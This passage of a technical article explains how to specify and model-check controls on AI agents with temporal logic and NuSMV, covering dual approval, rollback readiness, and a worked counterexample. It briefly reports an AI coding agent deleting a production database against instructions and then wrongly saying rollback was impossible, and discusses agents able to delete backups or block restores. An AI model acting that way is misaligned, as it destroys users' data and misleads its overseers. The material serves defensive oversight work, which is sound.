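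In effect, the first deployment needs no approval, and each later one needs an approval given after the previous deployment. If an agent can delete a database, its first action is the most important one to check.

The policy language has no past operators, so it cannot express the fresh-approval rule. It also cannot negate an event on the left of "until", which rules out `!deploy U approve`. Xavier and colleagues report that none of their 15 policies needed a past operator, but they acknowledge that the same team designed the language and chose the policies.

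A separate check in the tool comes closer to dual control. It removes the human steps from the graph and looks for a remaining path to a sensitive tool. If there is none, every path to a sensitive tool passes through a human step first. This is a precedence rule for one approval, and if the graph contains a loop that returns to the sensitive tool without another human step, one review covers every later use.

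*AgentVerify* (Fang, 2026) presents a library of LTL rules for agents, one of which requires human approval in the step immediately before any high-risk tool call. In NuSMV's notation, this rule would be roughly `G (highrisk -> Y approval)`.

Whether this rule works depends on when `approval` is true. Fang maps each event to a state, which suggests that `approval` is true only at the moment the reviewer approves. In that case, the rule rejects a valid run in which the reviewer approves, the backup job takes a snapshot and then the agent deploys. The rule also cannot be extended to two reviewers who approve in separate steps, because only one approval can come immediately before the call. If `approval` instead stayed true until the orchestration layer cleared it at the next reset, the formula would be correct for one reviewer, and adding a second condition of the same kind would give dual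 control.

Another rule in Fang's library requires a human confirmation between one and k steps after a critical action, which makes it a response rule with a deadline. An agent that wipes a database satisfies the rule if somebody confirms the deletion within k steps. The deadline technically makes the rule a safety property, but the data is already gone when the deadline passes. Fang also gives a verbal example of the precedence pattern, "every file deletion must be preceded by a confirmation". The rule for high-risk calls is stricter than this example, and the rule for critical actions reverses its order by putting the confirmation after the action.

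### Delegation in a bank's loan process

Researchers applied NuSMV to rules of this kind long before AI agents needed approval. *A Workflow Instance-based Model-checking Approach to Analysing Organisational Controls* (Schaad and Sohr, 2006) models how a bank grants a loan. A preprocessing clerk enters and checks the customer's data. A postprocessing clerk then obtains credit ratings, chooses a product and prices it. A supervisor takes over some of these decisions for amounts above 100,000. Finally, the customer and the bank sign.

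Schaad and Sohr studied what happens when employees delegate tasks to colleagues and later take them back. A bank that assigns tasks correctly in the morning may still have one person doing two incompatible tasks by the afternoon.

They wrote the model in SMV, NuSMV's input language. It has yes-or-no variables for facts such as whether a user holds a role or is carrying out a task, and a variable for the current step of the process. The variable for "above 100,000" can start as true or false but then stays constant, so a single check covers both kinds of loan. Delegation is a separate step, after which the task belongs to the colleague.

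The simplest separation rule forbids a user from being active as both a preprocessing and a postprocessing clerk at the same time. With shorter variable names, it is `G !(pre & post)`. Schaad and Sohr point out that the user could still take on the roles one after the other. They suggest `G (pre -> !F post)` instead, which forbids anyone who has been a preprocessing clerk from becoming a postprocessing clerk later. This formula still allows the opposite order. If the process allows it too, for example because it contains a loop, the bank also needs `G (post -> !F pre)`.

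Another rule requires an independent clerk to verify the data of industrial customers. For a user u, the formula is:

```
G (industrial -> !(verify_u & Y input_u))
```

The `Y` makes this prohibition too weak because it covers only the immediately preceding step. If u enters the data, something else happens and u then verifies the data, the formula is still true. This happens in Schaad and Sohr's example of a harmful delegation, where clerk 1 has entered the data and clerk 2, who is supposed to verify it, delegates the verification to clerk 1. The delegation is a step between the entry and the verification, so the formula as printed would accept the run. Replacing `Y` with `O` would fix this. Schaad and Sohr use `O` in another rule, which lets a user take back only a task that the same user delegated earlier.

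A third formula has a more ordinary logical mistake. It is meant to ensure that a different clerk does the internal rating if the credit bureau's rating is negative. The printed formula, `G (!ratingOK -> (bureau_u & !X internal_u))`, instead requires user u to be querying the bureau at every step while the rating is negative. It should require that if u queries the bureau, u does not do the internal rating. To cover the whole process, it would also have to bar u from doing the internal rating at any later step, not just the next one.

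Schaad and Sohr report specifying and checking such rules with NuSMV, but they give no counterexamples or running times. Their paper shows how to combine roles, tasks and delegation in one model, but without those results it is weaker evidence that the bank's process was safe. *Model checking authorization requirements in business processes* (Armando, 2014) describes building such combined models as slow and error-prone, and proposes writing the workflow and the access rules separately while keeping the analysis automatic. Its example is also a loan process with delegation.

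The release agent has the same problem if reviewer B goes on holiday and delegates approval to reviewer A. Two approvals from A would satisfy a formula that requires approval "as first reviewer" and "as second reviewer". They would not satisfy a formula that requires two different people, but then the release has to wait for B. Schaad and Sohr describe the same choice for their clerks: either the colleague cannot carry out the delegated task or the process breaks the separation rule.

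### Whether anyone can still complete the workflow

A gate that refuses every deployment satisfies the fresh-approval rule perfectly. A company also needs to know that its rules leave some way to get work done. Crampton, Huth and Kuo, in *Authorization Enforcement in Workflows*, study this question, which they call realizability. A workflow is realizable if there is a function α that assigns a user to every task such that:

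- each user α(t) has authorisation for task t, and
- the assignment satisfies every constraint between tasks, such as α(t) ≠ α(t′) when t and t′ need different people.

Their example is a purchase order with six tasks, from creating the order to approving the payment. One constraint is that the person who signs for the delivered goods must not also countersign.

A smaller example shows how a workflow can get stuck. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe may all request a release, but only Ana and Ben may approve one, and the request and two approvals must come from three different people. The workflow is realizable because Chloe can make the request and Ana and Ben can approve it. But if Ana makes the request, Ben is the only approver left, so the release can never go ahead, even though nobody has broken a rule.

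Crampton and colleagues propose a gate that grants a user's request to perform a task only if the user is authorized and the rest of the workflow would still be realizable afterwards. In the example, the gate would refuse Ana's request even though she normally has the right to make one.

NuSMV can find an assignment by searching for a counterexample. An LTL formula describes a complete assignment that obeys all the constraints, and NuSMV checks the negation of that formula against a model in which any state can follow any other. If a suitable assignment exists, the negated formula is false on some trace, and NuSMV prints the trace containing that assignment as a counterexample.

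Each position in this trace contains a group of tasks and a group of users, and does not represent a moment in time. Any user at a position may perform any task at that position. The gate can then look up a request in these groups instead of running a new search. However, the groups cover only some of the possible assignments, so the gate may refuse a request that would have caused no problem.

Crampton and colleagues tested the LTL method on random workflows with equal numbers of users and tasks. When every user was authorised for every task, it handled at least 150 users. A competing method, which stores all the solutions in a binary decision diagram, failed above 20. The running time of both methods seemed to grow exponentially. In a separate test with half of all possible authorisations, the LTL method consistently failed above 230 users. These limits were measured on an old desktop computer,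 and a release with five approvers is far smaller.

The people in an assignment may also be unavailable when a deployment needs approval. NIST tells organisations in its catalogue to consider the risk of dual authorisation when public or environmental safety requires an immediate response. If the company has only one reviewer on call at night, the release agent cannot deploy an urgent fix until the morning. The company can accept that delay, put a second reviewer on call or allow an emergency exception. The formula must include any such exception, or the model checker will report every emergency deployment as a violation.

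### Independent judgements and hyperproperties

If two reviewers each miss one faulty change in ten and their mistakes are independent, both will miss the same faulty change one time in a hundred. But if reviewer B always copies reviewer A, both miss one in ten, and the second approval adds nothing. No LTL formula can require independence, because any formula that holds on every trace of a workflow with independent reviewers also holds on every trace when B copies A.

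To see why, consider a single change that each reviewer either approves or rejects. When the reviewers decide independently, there are four possible outcomes:

| Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Possible if independent | Possible if B copies A |
|---|---|---|---|
| approves | approves | yes | yes |
| approves | rejects | yes | no |
| rejects | approves | yes | no |
| rejects | rejects | yes | yes |

No rule that is checked trace by trace can express independence. All four traces of the independent workflow would have to satisfy such a rule, and both traces of the copying workflow are among those four, so the copying workflow would satisfy it too. In general, removing traces from a system can never make it break a rule of this kind, but it can remove independence, which depends on which other outcomes were possible.

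Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider introduced the term "hyperproperties" for properties of whole sets of traces. A suitable hyperproperty for the two reviewers is that for any two traces π and π′ with the same change under review, there is a third trace in which A decides as in π and B decides as in π′. The copying workflow violates this property because if both approve in π and both reject in π′, the third trace would need A to approve and B to reject, which never happens. Extensions of LTL such as HyperLTL can express this property by naming several traces, but NuSMV's LTL formulas refer to one trace at a time.

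Even this condition is weaker than real independence. If B copies A in 99 cases out of 100 and decides freely in the remaining one, all four outcomes are possible and the condition holds. Detecting this dependence requires knowing how often each outcome occurs, but an ordinary NuSMV model only represents which outcomes are possible.

An engineer can still check whether the software reveals A's decision to B too early. The check compares two runs whose inputs differ only in A's decision, and requires B's screen to show the same information in both until B has voted. NuSMV can do this if the engineer puts two copies of the workflow into one model and runs them in step. The requirement then becomes an invariant of the combined model. The check would catch a review page that displays "A has approved" above B's button, but not A telling B outside the software.

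## Rollback readiness as a temporal property

The fresh-approval rule depends only on what happened before the deployment. Rollback readiness is harder to express because it also depends on what happens afterward. A snapshot helps only if it still exists when somebody needs it. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that operate networks and computer systems, lists rollback readiness among the constraints on such agents, along with policy compliance and limits on how far a change can spread. An engineer who wants to check it has at least four rules to choose from.

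### Four readings

As before, `deploy` is true only in the step where the orchestration layer deploys the change. `snapshot` is true while an unexpired snapshot exists. `request` is true in a step where somebody asks for a rollback. `closed` is true in the step where the rollback period ends, for example because the team accepts the new version for good. `restored` is true while production is in the state it had before the deployment.

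| Name | Meaning | Formula | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot rule | A valid snapshot exists at deployment | `G (deploy -> snapshot)` | safety (an invariant) |
| Retention rule | The snapshot stays valid until the rollback period ends | `G (deploy -> (snapshot W closed))` | safety |
| Request rule | Every rollback request is eventually met | `G (request -> F restored)` | liveness |
| Possibility rule | Restoration is always possible | `AG EF restored` | not expressible in LTL |

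The snapshot rule is the easiest to enforce because the gate only has to check that a snapshot exists. But a snapshot that expires a minute after the deployment still satisfies the rule.

The retention rule closes that gap if the company defines the rollback period independently of the snapshot. An engineer might reason that a change is reversible for as long as its snapshot exists, and therefore define `closed` as `!snapshot`. The condition then becomes `snapshot W !snapshot`, which is true of every trace because `snapshot` either stays true forever or holds until it first becomes false. The company could avoid this by ending the rollback period after a fixed seven days or when a named person accepts the change.

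If the period can't end in the same step as the deployment, the retention rule is equivalent to `G ((!closed S deploy) -> snapshot)`. The condition `!closed S deploy` is true from a deployment until the period ends. The formula refers only to the past and the present, so a history variable turns it into an invariant. The orchestration layer needs a second gate that refuses any request to delete the snapshot while `!closed S deploy` is true, although a disk failure could still destroy the snapshot.

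The request rule is about the restoration itself. However, a workflow with no backups satisfies it if nobody ever asks for a rollback, so the rule can't replace the others.

### Fairness and deadlines

The request rule fails in most models unless the engineer adds something to it. Suppose someone requests a rollback and the restore job takes three steps. At each step, either the job advances or something else happens, such as reviewer A approving the next change or withdrawing that approval. The model therefore allows a trace in which A approves and withdraws forever and the job never advances. A model checker would print that trace as a counterexample, although no real reviewer behaves this way.

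A fairness assumption excludes such traces. Let `canRun` be true whenever the restore job is able to advance, and `run` whenever it does advance. There are two common versions:

- Weak fairness, `F G canRun -> G F run`: if the job is able to advance at every step from some point on, it advances again and again.
- Strong fairness, `G F canRun -> G F run`: if the job is able to advance again and again, even with interruptions, it advances again and again.

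The difference between weak and strong fairness matters if the restore job shares its storage with other jobs. `canRun` becomes false whenever another job takes the storage and true again when that job finishes. Weak fairness allows a trace in which another job always takes the storage before the restore job can run, and strong fairness excludes it. The engineer then checks `fair -> G (request -> F restored)`, where `fair` stands for the chosen assumption.

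A fairness assumption is a claim about the real restore job that the model checker does not test. If the job can hang, the formula may pass even though a real restoration might never finish. Even when the assumption is true, the rule sets no deadline, so a restoration that takes a year satisfies it.

A deadline is usually closer to what the company wants. If a timer starts at the request and produces the event `timeout` after, say, four hours, the rule becomes:

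```
G (request -> (!timeout W restored))
```

This is a safety property, because a timeout before restoration violates it regardless of what happens later. A program that monitors the live system can also detect the violation. But the model now has to represent time. If the restore job can take any number of steps and the timer can go off at any step, the checker will find a trace in which the timer goes off first. The engineer has to specify durations, such as a maximum of three hours for the job, based on measurements of real restorations.

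### Why LTL cannot express that restoration is possible

A company may want to keep the option to roll back without requiring every deployment to end in a rollback or every request to succeed by a deadline. Computation tree logic (CTL) can express this because it pairs each temporal operator with either `A`, meaning "on every continuation from this state", or `E`, meaning "on at least one". `EF restored` is therefore true in a state if some continuation from that state reaches a restored state. `AG EF restored` requires this in every state that the workflow can reach.

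No LTL formula has the same meaning. The proof uses two small models that both start in a state called `live`, where the change is in production.

| Model | Transitions | Traces | `AG EF restored` |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | `live` to `live`, `live` to `restored`, `restored` to `restored` | live forever, or live for some steps and then restored forever | true |
| B | `live` to `live` | live forever | false |

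Suppose that some LTL formula φ were equivalent to `AG EF restored`.

1. Model A satisfies `AG EF restored`, since it can move from `live` to `restored` at any time. So it also satisfies φ.
2. A model satisfies an LTL formula only if all its traces do. So φ is true of every trace of A, including the one that stays live forever.
3. That trace is the only trace of B, so B satisfies φ.
4. But restoration is impossible in B, so B does not satisfy `AG EF restored`. This contradicts the equivalence.

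The argument does not depend on which operators φ contains, so adding past operators or lengthening the formula doesn't help. LTL formulas can't express independence between two reviewers for the same reason.

Two models with the same traces can differ in whether restoration is possible. Suppose model C has two starting states, both labeled `live`. In one, the backup works, and production can stay live or move to `restored`. In the other, the backup is corrupt, and production can only stay live. C and A have the same traces. Farzan (2020), in *Computational Tree Logic (CTL)*, gives the general result that models with the same traces satisfy the same linear-time properties, provided that no state is a dead end. LTL therefore can't distinguish a workflow that can always be restored from one in which chance determines at deployment whether restoration is possible. CTL can, because the state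 with the corrupt backup in C violates `EF restored`.

An engineer who has to stay within LTL can expose the hidden difference between A and C by adding a variable for whether the backup works. Their traces then differ, and a rule like the snapshot rule can require a working backup. The engineer still has to argue separately that a working backup is enough to make restoration possible.

*Model-Checking* (Kfoury, 2018) states that LTL can't express possibility and CTL can't express fairness. CTL can express the request rule without a fairness assumption, as `AG (request -> AF restored)`, but not the version that begins with one. Writing both that version and the possibility rule as formulas therefore requires both logics, and NuSMV accepts both.

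`AG EF restored` also has no end date, so a company that deletes old snapshots after accepting a change would violate it. If `open` is true during the rollback period, `AG (open -> EF restored)` limits the requirement to that period.

### Who has to cooperate

`EF restored` is true if any path leads to restoration, no matter who has to act. If the only such path requires a tool call by the agent, the formula is true even if the agent never makes that call.

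In *Remediation*, Vanlightly describes how Replit's coding agent deleted Jason Lemkin's production database after he had told it not to touch anything, then said a rollback was impossible. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and recovered his data, which he could do because the rollback did not depend on the agent. If it had, `AG EF restored` would still have been true of the workflow, but Lemkin would have needed the cooperation of an agent that had said the rollback was impossible.

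Logics of strategies, such as alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), make this distinction. In ATL, the formula `⟨⟨operators⟩⟩ F restored` means that the operators have a strategy that leads to restoration whatever the agent and everyone else do. A strategy is a rule that determines the operators' next step from what has happened so far. The formula `⟨⟨∅⟩⟩ G ⟨⟨operators⟩⟩ F restored` requires such a strategy in every reachable state, with `⟨⟨∅⟩⟩ G` corresponding to `AG`.

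NuSMV does not check ATL, but an engineer can approximate the ATL check in CTL by removing the agent's own restore call from the model and checking `AG EF restored` again. If the formula still holds, people can restore production without the agent's help, even after any damage the agent can do beforehand, because `AG` covers every state the agent can bring about. The check does not detect whether the agent can block a restore that is under way. If the agent can cancel each restore job that an operator starts, `EF restored` is still true because the agent might not cancel the next one, but the ATL formula is false.

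Research on automated planning uses a similar notion for single actions. According to *POLAR* (2026), an action is reversible in classical planning if some sequence of further actions restores the initial state. This condition is `EF restored`, evaluated right after the action, and it does not specify who would carry out the sequence.

### Snapshots and compensating actions

There are two main ways to undo an agent's work. Restoring a snapshot replaces the current state with an earlier one. A compensating action keeps the original action on record and offsets its effect, as a refund offsets a payment. The customer's bank statement then shows both the payment and the refund.

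Databases have long used compensating actions in the saga pattern, which Garcia-Molina and Salem described in 1987. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes the pattern as breaking a long transaction into small ones, each with an operation that can undo its effects. If steps T1, T2 and T3 have succeeded and T4 fails, the system runs the compensations C3, C2 and C1, in that order.

Suppose the release agent creates a database table, starts a new version that writes to the table, and then switches customers to that version. A rollback has to undo these steps in reverse order by switching the customers back, stopping the new version and then deleting the table. If it deleted the table first, the version that customers were still using would break. For a single rollback, `G (deleteTable -> O stopVersion)` expresses part of this order.

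*Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) presents a verified model of a program that runs agents' tool calls this way. The program waits for each external call to finish before issuing the next, and if the transaction fails, it compensates the completed calls in reverse order. The verification covers the order of the calls but does not establish that a compensation, such as a refund, will succeed. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that a compensation is a separate operation with its own permissions, dependencies and failures. For example, an agent may be allowed to charge a card but not to refund it.

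The counterpart of the snapshot rule is therefore `G (act -> compensable)`, where `compensable` means that a suitable operation exists and someone has the permission and time to run it. The gate needs a source for this information. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that lets tools carry labels such as "read-only" or "destructive". *Can You Undo It?* (2026) notes that these labels don't directly state which action reverses a call, who may carry it out, what it costs or how long it remains available.

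Asking the language model to fill this gap reintroduces the unpredictability that the gate is supposed to contain. *Robust Agent Compensation* criticises an earlier system, SagaLLM, for using prompts to find each compensating operation and its inputs. Vanlightly describes a failure of this kind in Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent. The agent tried to create a folder, did not detect that the command had failed, and then moved a user's files one by one to the nonexistent folder, losing them. When the user asked it to undo this, it looked for the files in that folder. A list of completed steps is reliable for compensation only if the orchestration layer builds it from the actual results of the commands.

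Preparation also has to come before the action. *CoAgent* (2026) describes tools with three parts. The first part saves whatever an undo would need, the second carries out the action, and the third is a script that restores the earlier state. For a command that deletes a database, the first part copies the structure and all the rows, because nothing can reconstruct them afterwards. The framework discards the saved material once the agent's session commits its work, so the commit sets `closed` in the terms used above.

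Restoring a snapshot is simpler, but it can restore too much. If the snapshot includes the orchestration layer's records, a rollback brings back the two approvals the agent has already used, and the agent could deploy again without asking anyone. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) warns that restoring an agent can revive used-up authority and repeat irreversible actions. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports a study of five agent frameworks that demonstrated such failures, including a double payment. A company can prevent this by keeping approvals and payment records out of the snapshot. It can also add the event `restore` to `resetA` and `resetB` in the fresh-approval rule, so every rollback cancels all earlier approvals.

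Some systems combine the two methods. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes one called Planarian, which takes snapshots of local state and records compensating actions for changes elsewhere. It lists one assumption for Planarian, that the compensating actions exist and succeed.

### The point of no return

For some actions there is neither a snapshot nor an adequate compensation. The first such action in a workflow is its point of no return. If `sent` becomes true at that action and stays true, the strongest possibility rule that the workflow can satisfy is:

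```
AG (!sent -> EF restored)
```

This rule's usefulness depends on the order of the steps. If the agent emails all customers before it deploys, it has taken a step it can't undo before anybody knows whether the new version works. If it sends the email last, it can still reverse every earlier step when a problem appears.

*CoAgent* enforces a similar order among several agents that work at the same time. The framework treats external mail and payments as unrecoverable, and refuses such a call until every agent ahead of the caller in a fixed order has committed. Until then, a conflict with one of those agents could still force the caller to undo its work. Dual control is also most valuable for unrecoverable calls, because the two approvals are the last protection against a mistake.

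### Four difficult cases

The results below assume that restoring the snapshot is the only way to recover, and that somebody may request a rollback at any time during the rollback period. `snapshot` still means only that an unexpired snapshot exists. `restored` now means, more strictly, that the old version is running again, no data that the company needs is missing, and nobody outside the company is still relying on the change.

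| Case | Snapshot rule | Retention rule | Request rule | Possibility rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent has emailed customers about the change | true | true | false | false |
| The agent has converted a database, which has since accepted new orders | true | true | false | false |
| The snapshot was three days old at deployment | true | true | false | false |
| The agent's credentials allow it to delete the backup | true | false | false | false |

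The snapshot rule passes in all four cases, so a gate that enforces only this rule would allow every deployment. The request rule and the possibility rule fail in all four. In the fourth case, they fail however the engineer defines `restored`, because the agent can delete the only means of recovery. In the first three, they fail only because the definition is strict. If `restored` meant only that the old version is running again, both rules would pass in those cases, even with customers misinformed or orders missing. Defining `restored` is therefore most of the work of specifying rollback readiness.

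As Vanlightly says, an email that the wrong person has read cannot be unread. A correction may compensate for it, but some customers will have acted on the first message. The company can use the rule `G (send -> !(!closed S deploy))` to make the agent wait until the rollback period has ended before sending the email.

Suppose the agent changes the format of the order table at noon, a minute after a backup snapshot. By three o'clock, customers have placed 400 orders in the new format. Restoring the snapshot would bring back the old format but lose those orders. The workflow passed its point of no return when the first new order was placed, without anyone deciding that it should. The company could pause orders until the team has accepted the change, or prepare a compensating action, such as a script that converts new orders back to the old format.

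Under a seven-day retention limit, a three-day-old snapshot is still valid, but restoring it would lose the last three days of orders. The "since" pattern that keeps approvals fresh can also keep snapshots recent. The formula `G (deploy -> (!write S take))` allows deployment only if nobody has written to the database since the backup job took the snapshot. In a busy shop this condition never holds for long, so either the agent has to pause new orders before the snapshot or the company has to decide how many minutes of data it is willing to lose.

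**The deletable backup.** The retention rule fails when the agent can deploy and then delete the backup. The checker finds this trace only if the model includes the deletion as a possible step. If an engineer assumes in the model that only the backup job can change the backup, the check will pass even if the agent's real credentials allow it to delete the backup. Vanlightly recommends read-only backups. Separate credentials for the backup store would also stop the agent from deleting the backup in the real system, so the model could correctly omit that step.

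None of these rules covers a backup job that reports success but has saved an unusable copy.

### STRATUS

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) built *STRATUS*, a system for repairing cloud services, around a formal rollback condition. One agent detects failures, another diagnoses them, a third attempts repairs and the fourth undoes failed repairs. A fixed state machine determines which agent runs next.

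The condition uses a score μ for how badly the service is doing:

μ(s) = w₁ · (number of alerts) + w₂ · (number of broken service agreements) + w₃ · (number of unhealthy machines)

The weights are positive, and the score is infinite if the whole system is down. The repair agent works in transactions of at most 20 commands. It records the current state before each transaction and keeps the result if the system is still running and the score is no higher than before. Otherwise, the undo agent restores the recorded state.

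Chen and colleagues prove that no state between transactions has a higher score than the state in which the system first detected the failure. They call this condition transactional no-regression. The proof shows that it holds at each step, because reading changes nothing, a transaction that the repair agent keeps does not raise the score, and undoing a transaction restores the state before it. In one of their examples, a faulty repair raises the score from 15 to 24 and then to 30, and the undo brings it back to 15. The other agents see only the two values of 15. Customers would presumably notice the 30, since it is hidden only from the other agents.

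The proof rests on three assumptions:

- Only one agent at a time can change the system.
- Undo restores the recorded state exactly.
- Transactions have a maximum length.

The proof assumes exact undo, which is the rollback readiness a company would most like to establish. The implementation tries to make this assumption true by rejecting any action that has no undo operation or replacing it with a reversible one, such as moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. A stack records each change and the earlier state of whatever it affected, and the undo agent works back through the stack. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo remains difficult for data inside applications and for interactions with outside systems, and that their rules may not catch every destructive action. Such an action could also leave the score unchanged, because deleting a backup need not trigger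 an alert or make a machine unhealthy.

Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on simulated cloud failures, using GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. It solved 9 of 13 repair problems (69.2%) in a benchmark called AIOpsLab, where the best competing agent solved 46.2%. On ITBench, another benchmark, it solved 9 of 18 (50%), compared with 9.2% for that benchmark's own agent. In eight of the ITBench problems, STRATUS restarted the failing parts, which removed the artificial fault because the program that injected it no longer recognised them. They note that this may not work for real faults that survive a restart.

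A comparison on the 13 AIOpsLab problems shows what undo contributed:

| Version | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| One attempt only | 2 of 13 (15.4%) |
| Several attempts, without undo between them | 3 of 13 (23.1%) |
| Several attempts, with undo between them | 9 of 13 (69.2%) |

Further attempts helped little when the changes left by the previous attempt were not undone first. The sample is small, but a difference of six problems out of 13 is hard to attribute to chance alone. However, the comparison measures successful repairs, not how often an undo restored the earlier state exactly. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review that includes STRATUS, says that the evidence for such practices comes mainly from code repositories and test environments.

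### An order workflow with a missing recovery step

The STRATUS condition is a safety property. In *An LTL Semantics of Business Workflows with Recovery*, Ferrucci, Bersani and Mazzara (2014) examined liveness, or whether a workflow still finishes after a failure. Their example is an office that processes customer orders in ten activities, including a credit check, billing, shipping and archiving. The three possible kinds of failure are hardware, software and transport.

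The model specifies which failures each activity can cause, which it can repair and which can block it. If a failure that can block billing occurs while no activity that repairs it is running, billing never ends. Ferrucci and colleagues wrote both the workflow and the properties to check as LTL formulas. A program called Zot then looked for a trace that satisfied the workflow's formulas but violated the property being checked.

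| Property | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| If no failure occurs, the workflow ends | holds | 2.8 seconds |
| If a hardware failure and no other failure occurs, the workflow ends | fails | 3.9 seconds |
| Billing runs forever exactly when shipping does | holds | 3.8 seconds |
| Billing runs forever exactly when archiving does | fails | 3.8 seconds |

The workflow had a recovery step for software failures but none for hardware failures, so billing and shipping ran forever after the hardware failure. Ferrucci and colleagues propose adding a similar step for hardware. Testing an ordinary order would not have revealed this design error, because the workflow ends correctly when nothing fails.

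The model also includes the kind of progress assumption that the request rule needs. Under two of its formulas, an activity can run forever only because of a failure that no activity repairs. Without these formulas, billing could run forever without any such failure, and even the first property would not hold. The assumption is reasonable for software that either finishes or reports an error, but it excludes a job that hangs without reporting one.

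The positive results have two limits. Zot checked only traces that it could represent with at most 35 positions, so it would have missed any counterexample that needed more. The model also treats a failure as repaired once the right recovery activity runs, so it shows that the workflow reaches a recovery step but not whether that step restores anything.

### How much research covers rollback

Ding and colleagues surveyed 435 works relevant to AI agents that keep information between tasks. They found a way to roll back in only 27 of them, or about 6%, while 269 dealt with retrieving stored information. They had deliberately searched for work on rollback and related controls, so a lack of interest on their part does not explain the low number.

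The exact figure is uncertain. Two people independently classified a sample of 236 works, and at least one of them gave the rollback label to 19, but they agreed on only 11. The total also combines reverting an agent's stored memory, compensating for a half-finished task and undoing an effect in the outside world. The release agent needs to be able to undo outside effects, which Ding and colleagues say is rarer than the total suggests. Many of the 435 works concern memory in conversation, where there may be nothing outside the agent to undo, so the 6% is not an estimate for agents that deploy software.

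None of the 435 works in the survey, which covers work up to June 2026, reported how often recovery succeeded after an agent's stored information had been corrupted, or what resources it took. *UndoBench* (October 2026) begins to address this gap for tool-using agents. It tests them on 36 workflows from eight business areas and on 36 scenarios in which an outside system fails partway through. It scores how well an agent recovers separately from how well it completes the task when nothing fails.

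## How NuSMV checks the rules: a model worked by hand

Dual control and the snapshot rule both concern the moment of deployment, so one small model is enough to check both. The model below describes a release agent with a gate that clears a change if both approvals and a valid snapshot are in place. The agent deploys the cleared change in a later step. The faulty gate in the first example rechecked the snapshot at deployment, but this gate rechecks nothing, so any of the three conditions can lapse between clearance and deployment.

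### The model line by line

```
MODULE main
IVAR
  event : {reviewerA, reviewerB, backup, agent};
VAR
  a : boolean;
  b : boolean;
  s : boolean;
  stage : {waiting, cleared, live};
ASSIGN
  init(a) := FALSE;
  init(b) := FALSE;
  init(s) := FALSE;
  init(stage) := waiting;

  next(a) := (event = reviewerA & stage != live) ? !a : a;
  next(b) := (event = reviewerB & stage != live) ? !b : b;
  next(s) := (event = backup & stage != live) ? !s : s;
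  next(stage) := case
    event = agent & stage = waiting & a & b & s : cleared;
    event = agent & stage = cleared             : live;
    TRUE                                        : stage;
  esac;

INVARSPEC stage = live -> (a & b & s)
```

`IVAR` declares an input variable, which describes a step and is not part of any state. Here `event` determines who acts in the step: one of the two reviewers, the backup job or the agent. Nothing in the model restricts its value, so NuSMV tries all four values in every state. This is how the NuSMV model represents the language model's unpredictability.

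`VAR` declares the variables that make up a state. `a` and `b` are true while the reviewers' approvals are in force, like `okA` and `okB` earlier, and `s` is true while a valid snapshot exists. `stage` has three possible values. The four `init` lines start the model with `a`, `b` and `s` false and the change waiting.

The `next` lines give each variable's value after the step. The expression `c ? x : y` has the value x if c is true and y otherwise. If reviewer A acts and the change is not yet live, `a` flips, meaning A either approves or withdraws approval. Otherwise `a` keeps its value. The lines for `b` and `s` work the same way.

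In a `case` block, NuSMV uses the first line whose condition is true. If the agent acts while the change is waiting and all three conditions hold, the gate clears the change. If the agent acts while the change is cleared, the change goes live. The fault is that this line does not test `a`, `b` or `s`. The last line keeps the stage as it is, so a refused request leaves the whole state unchanged.

Once the change is live, every variable in the model keeps its value, so a live state shows the approvals and the snapshot as they were at deployment. Without this freeze, a reviewer who withdrew approval the day after a correct deployment would make the rule false. The freeze also prevents the model from testing the retention rule.

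The last line is the rule to check. Its LTL version is `LTLSPEC G (stage = live -> (a & b & s))`.

The model has 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 combinations of values. If `event` were an ordinary variable instead of an input variable, there would be four times as many. However, Cavada and colleagues state in the manual that `INVARSPEC` and `CTLSPEC` formulas may not mention an input variable. `LTLSPEC` formulas may, so an engineer could still use one to write a rule about events.

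### Searching level by level

NuSMV can check the invariant by searching outward from the initial state until a step reaches no new states. For this model, the search is short enough to do by hand.

| Depth | New states | Number | Breaking the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | waiting, no condition true | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | waiting, one true | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | waiting, two true | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | waiting, all three true | 1 | 0 |
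| 4 | cleared, all three true | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | cleared, two true (3); live, all three true (1) | 4 | 0 |
| 6 | cleared, one true (3); live, two true (3) | 6 | 3 |
| 7 | cleared, none true (1); live, one true (3) | 4 | 3 |
| 8 | live, none true | 1 | 1 |

The numbers add up to 24, so the workflow can reach every combination. Seven of these states break the rule, and the first three appear at depth 6. A checker that only has to decide whether the rule holds can stop at that depth.

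It then has to produce a trace. Cimatti and colleagues describe in their course how the checker rebuilds one by going backwards through the levels. Take the live state in which only the snapshot is missing. The only state at depth 5 that leads to it is the cleared state with the snapshot missing. Before that come the cleared state and the waiting state with all three conditions true. In NuSMV's layout, which shows only the values that have changed, the finished trace could be:

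```
-> State: 1.1 <-
  a = FALSE
  b = FALSE
  s = FALSE
  stage = waiting
-> Input: 1.2 <-
  event = reviewerA
-> State: 1.2 <-
  a = TRUE
-> Input: 1.3 <-
  event = reviewerB
-> State: 1.3 <-
  b = TRUE
-> Input: 1.4 <-
  event = backup
-> State: 1.4 <-
  s = TRUE
-> Input: 1.5 <-
  event = agent
-> State: 1.5 <-
  stage = cleared
-> Input: 1.6 <-
  event = backup
-> State: 1.6 <-
  s = FALSE
-> Input: 1.7 <-
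  event = agent
-> State: 1.7 <-
  stage = live
```

In the counterexample, both reviewers approve, the backup job takes a snapshot, the gate clears the change, the snapshot expires and the agent deploys. According to the manual, NuSMV's invariant check always prints a shortest counterexample, so no violation takes fewer than six steps.

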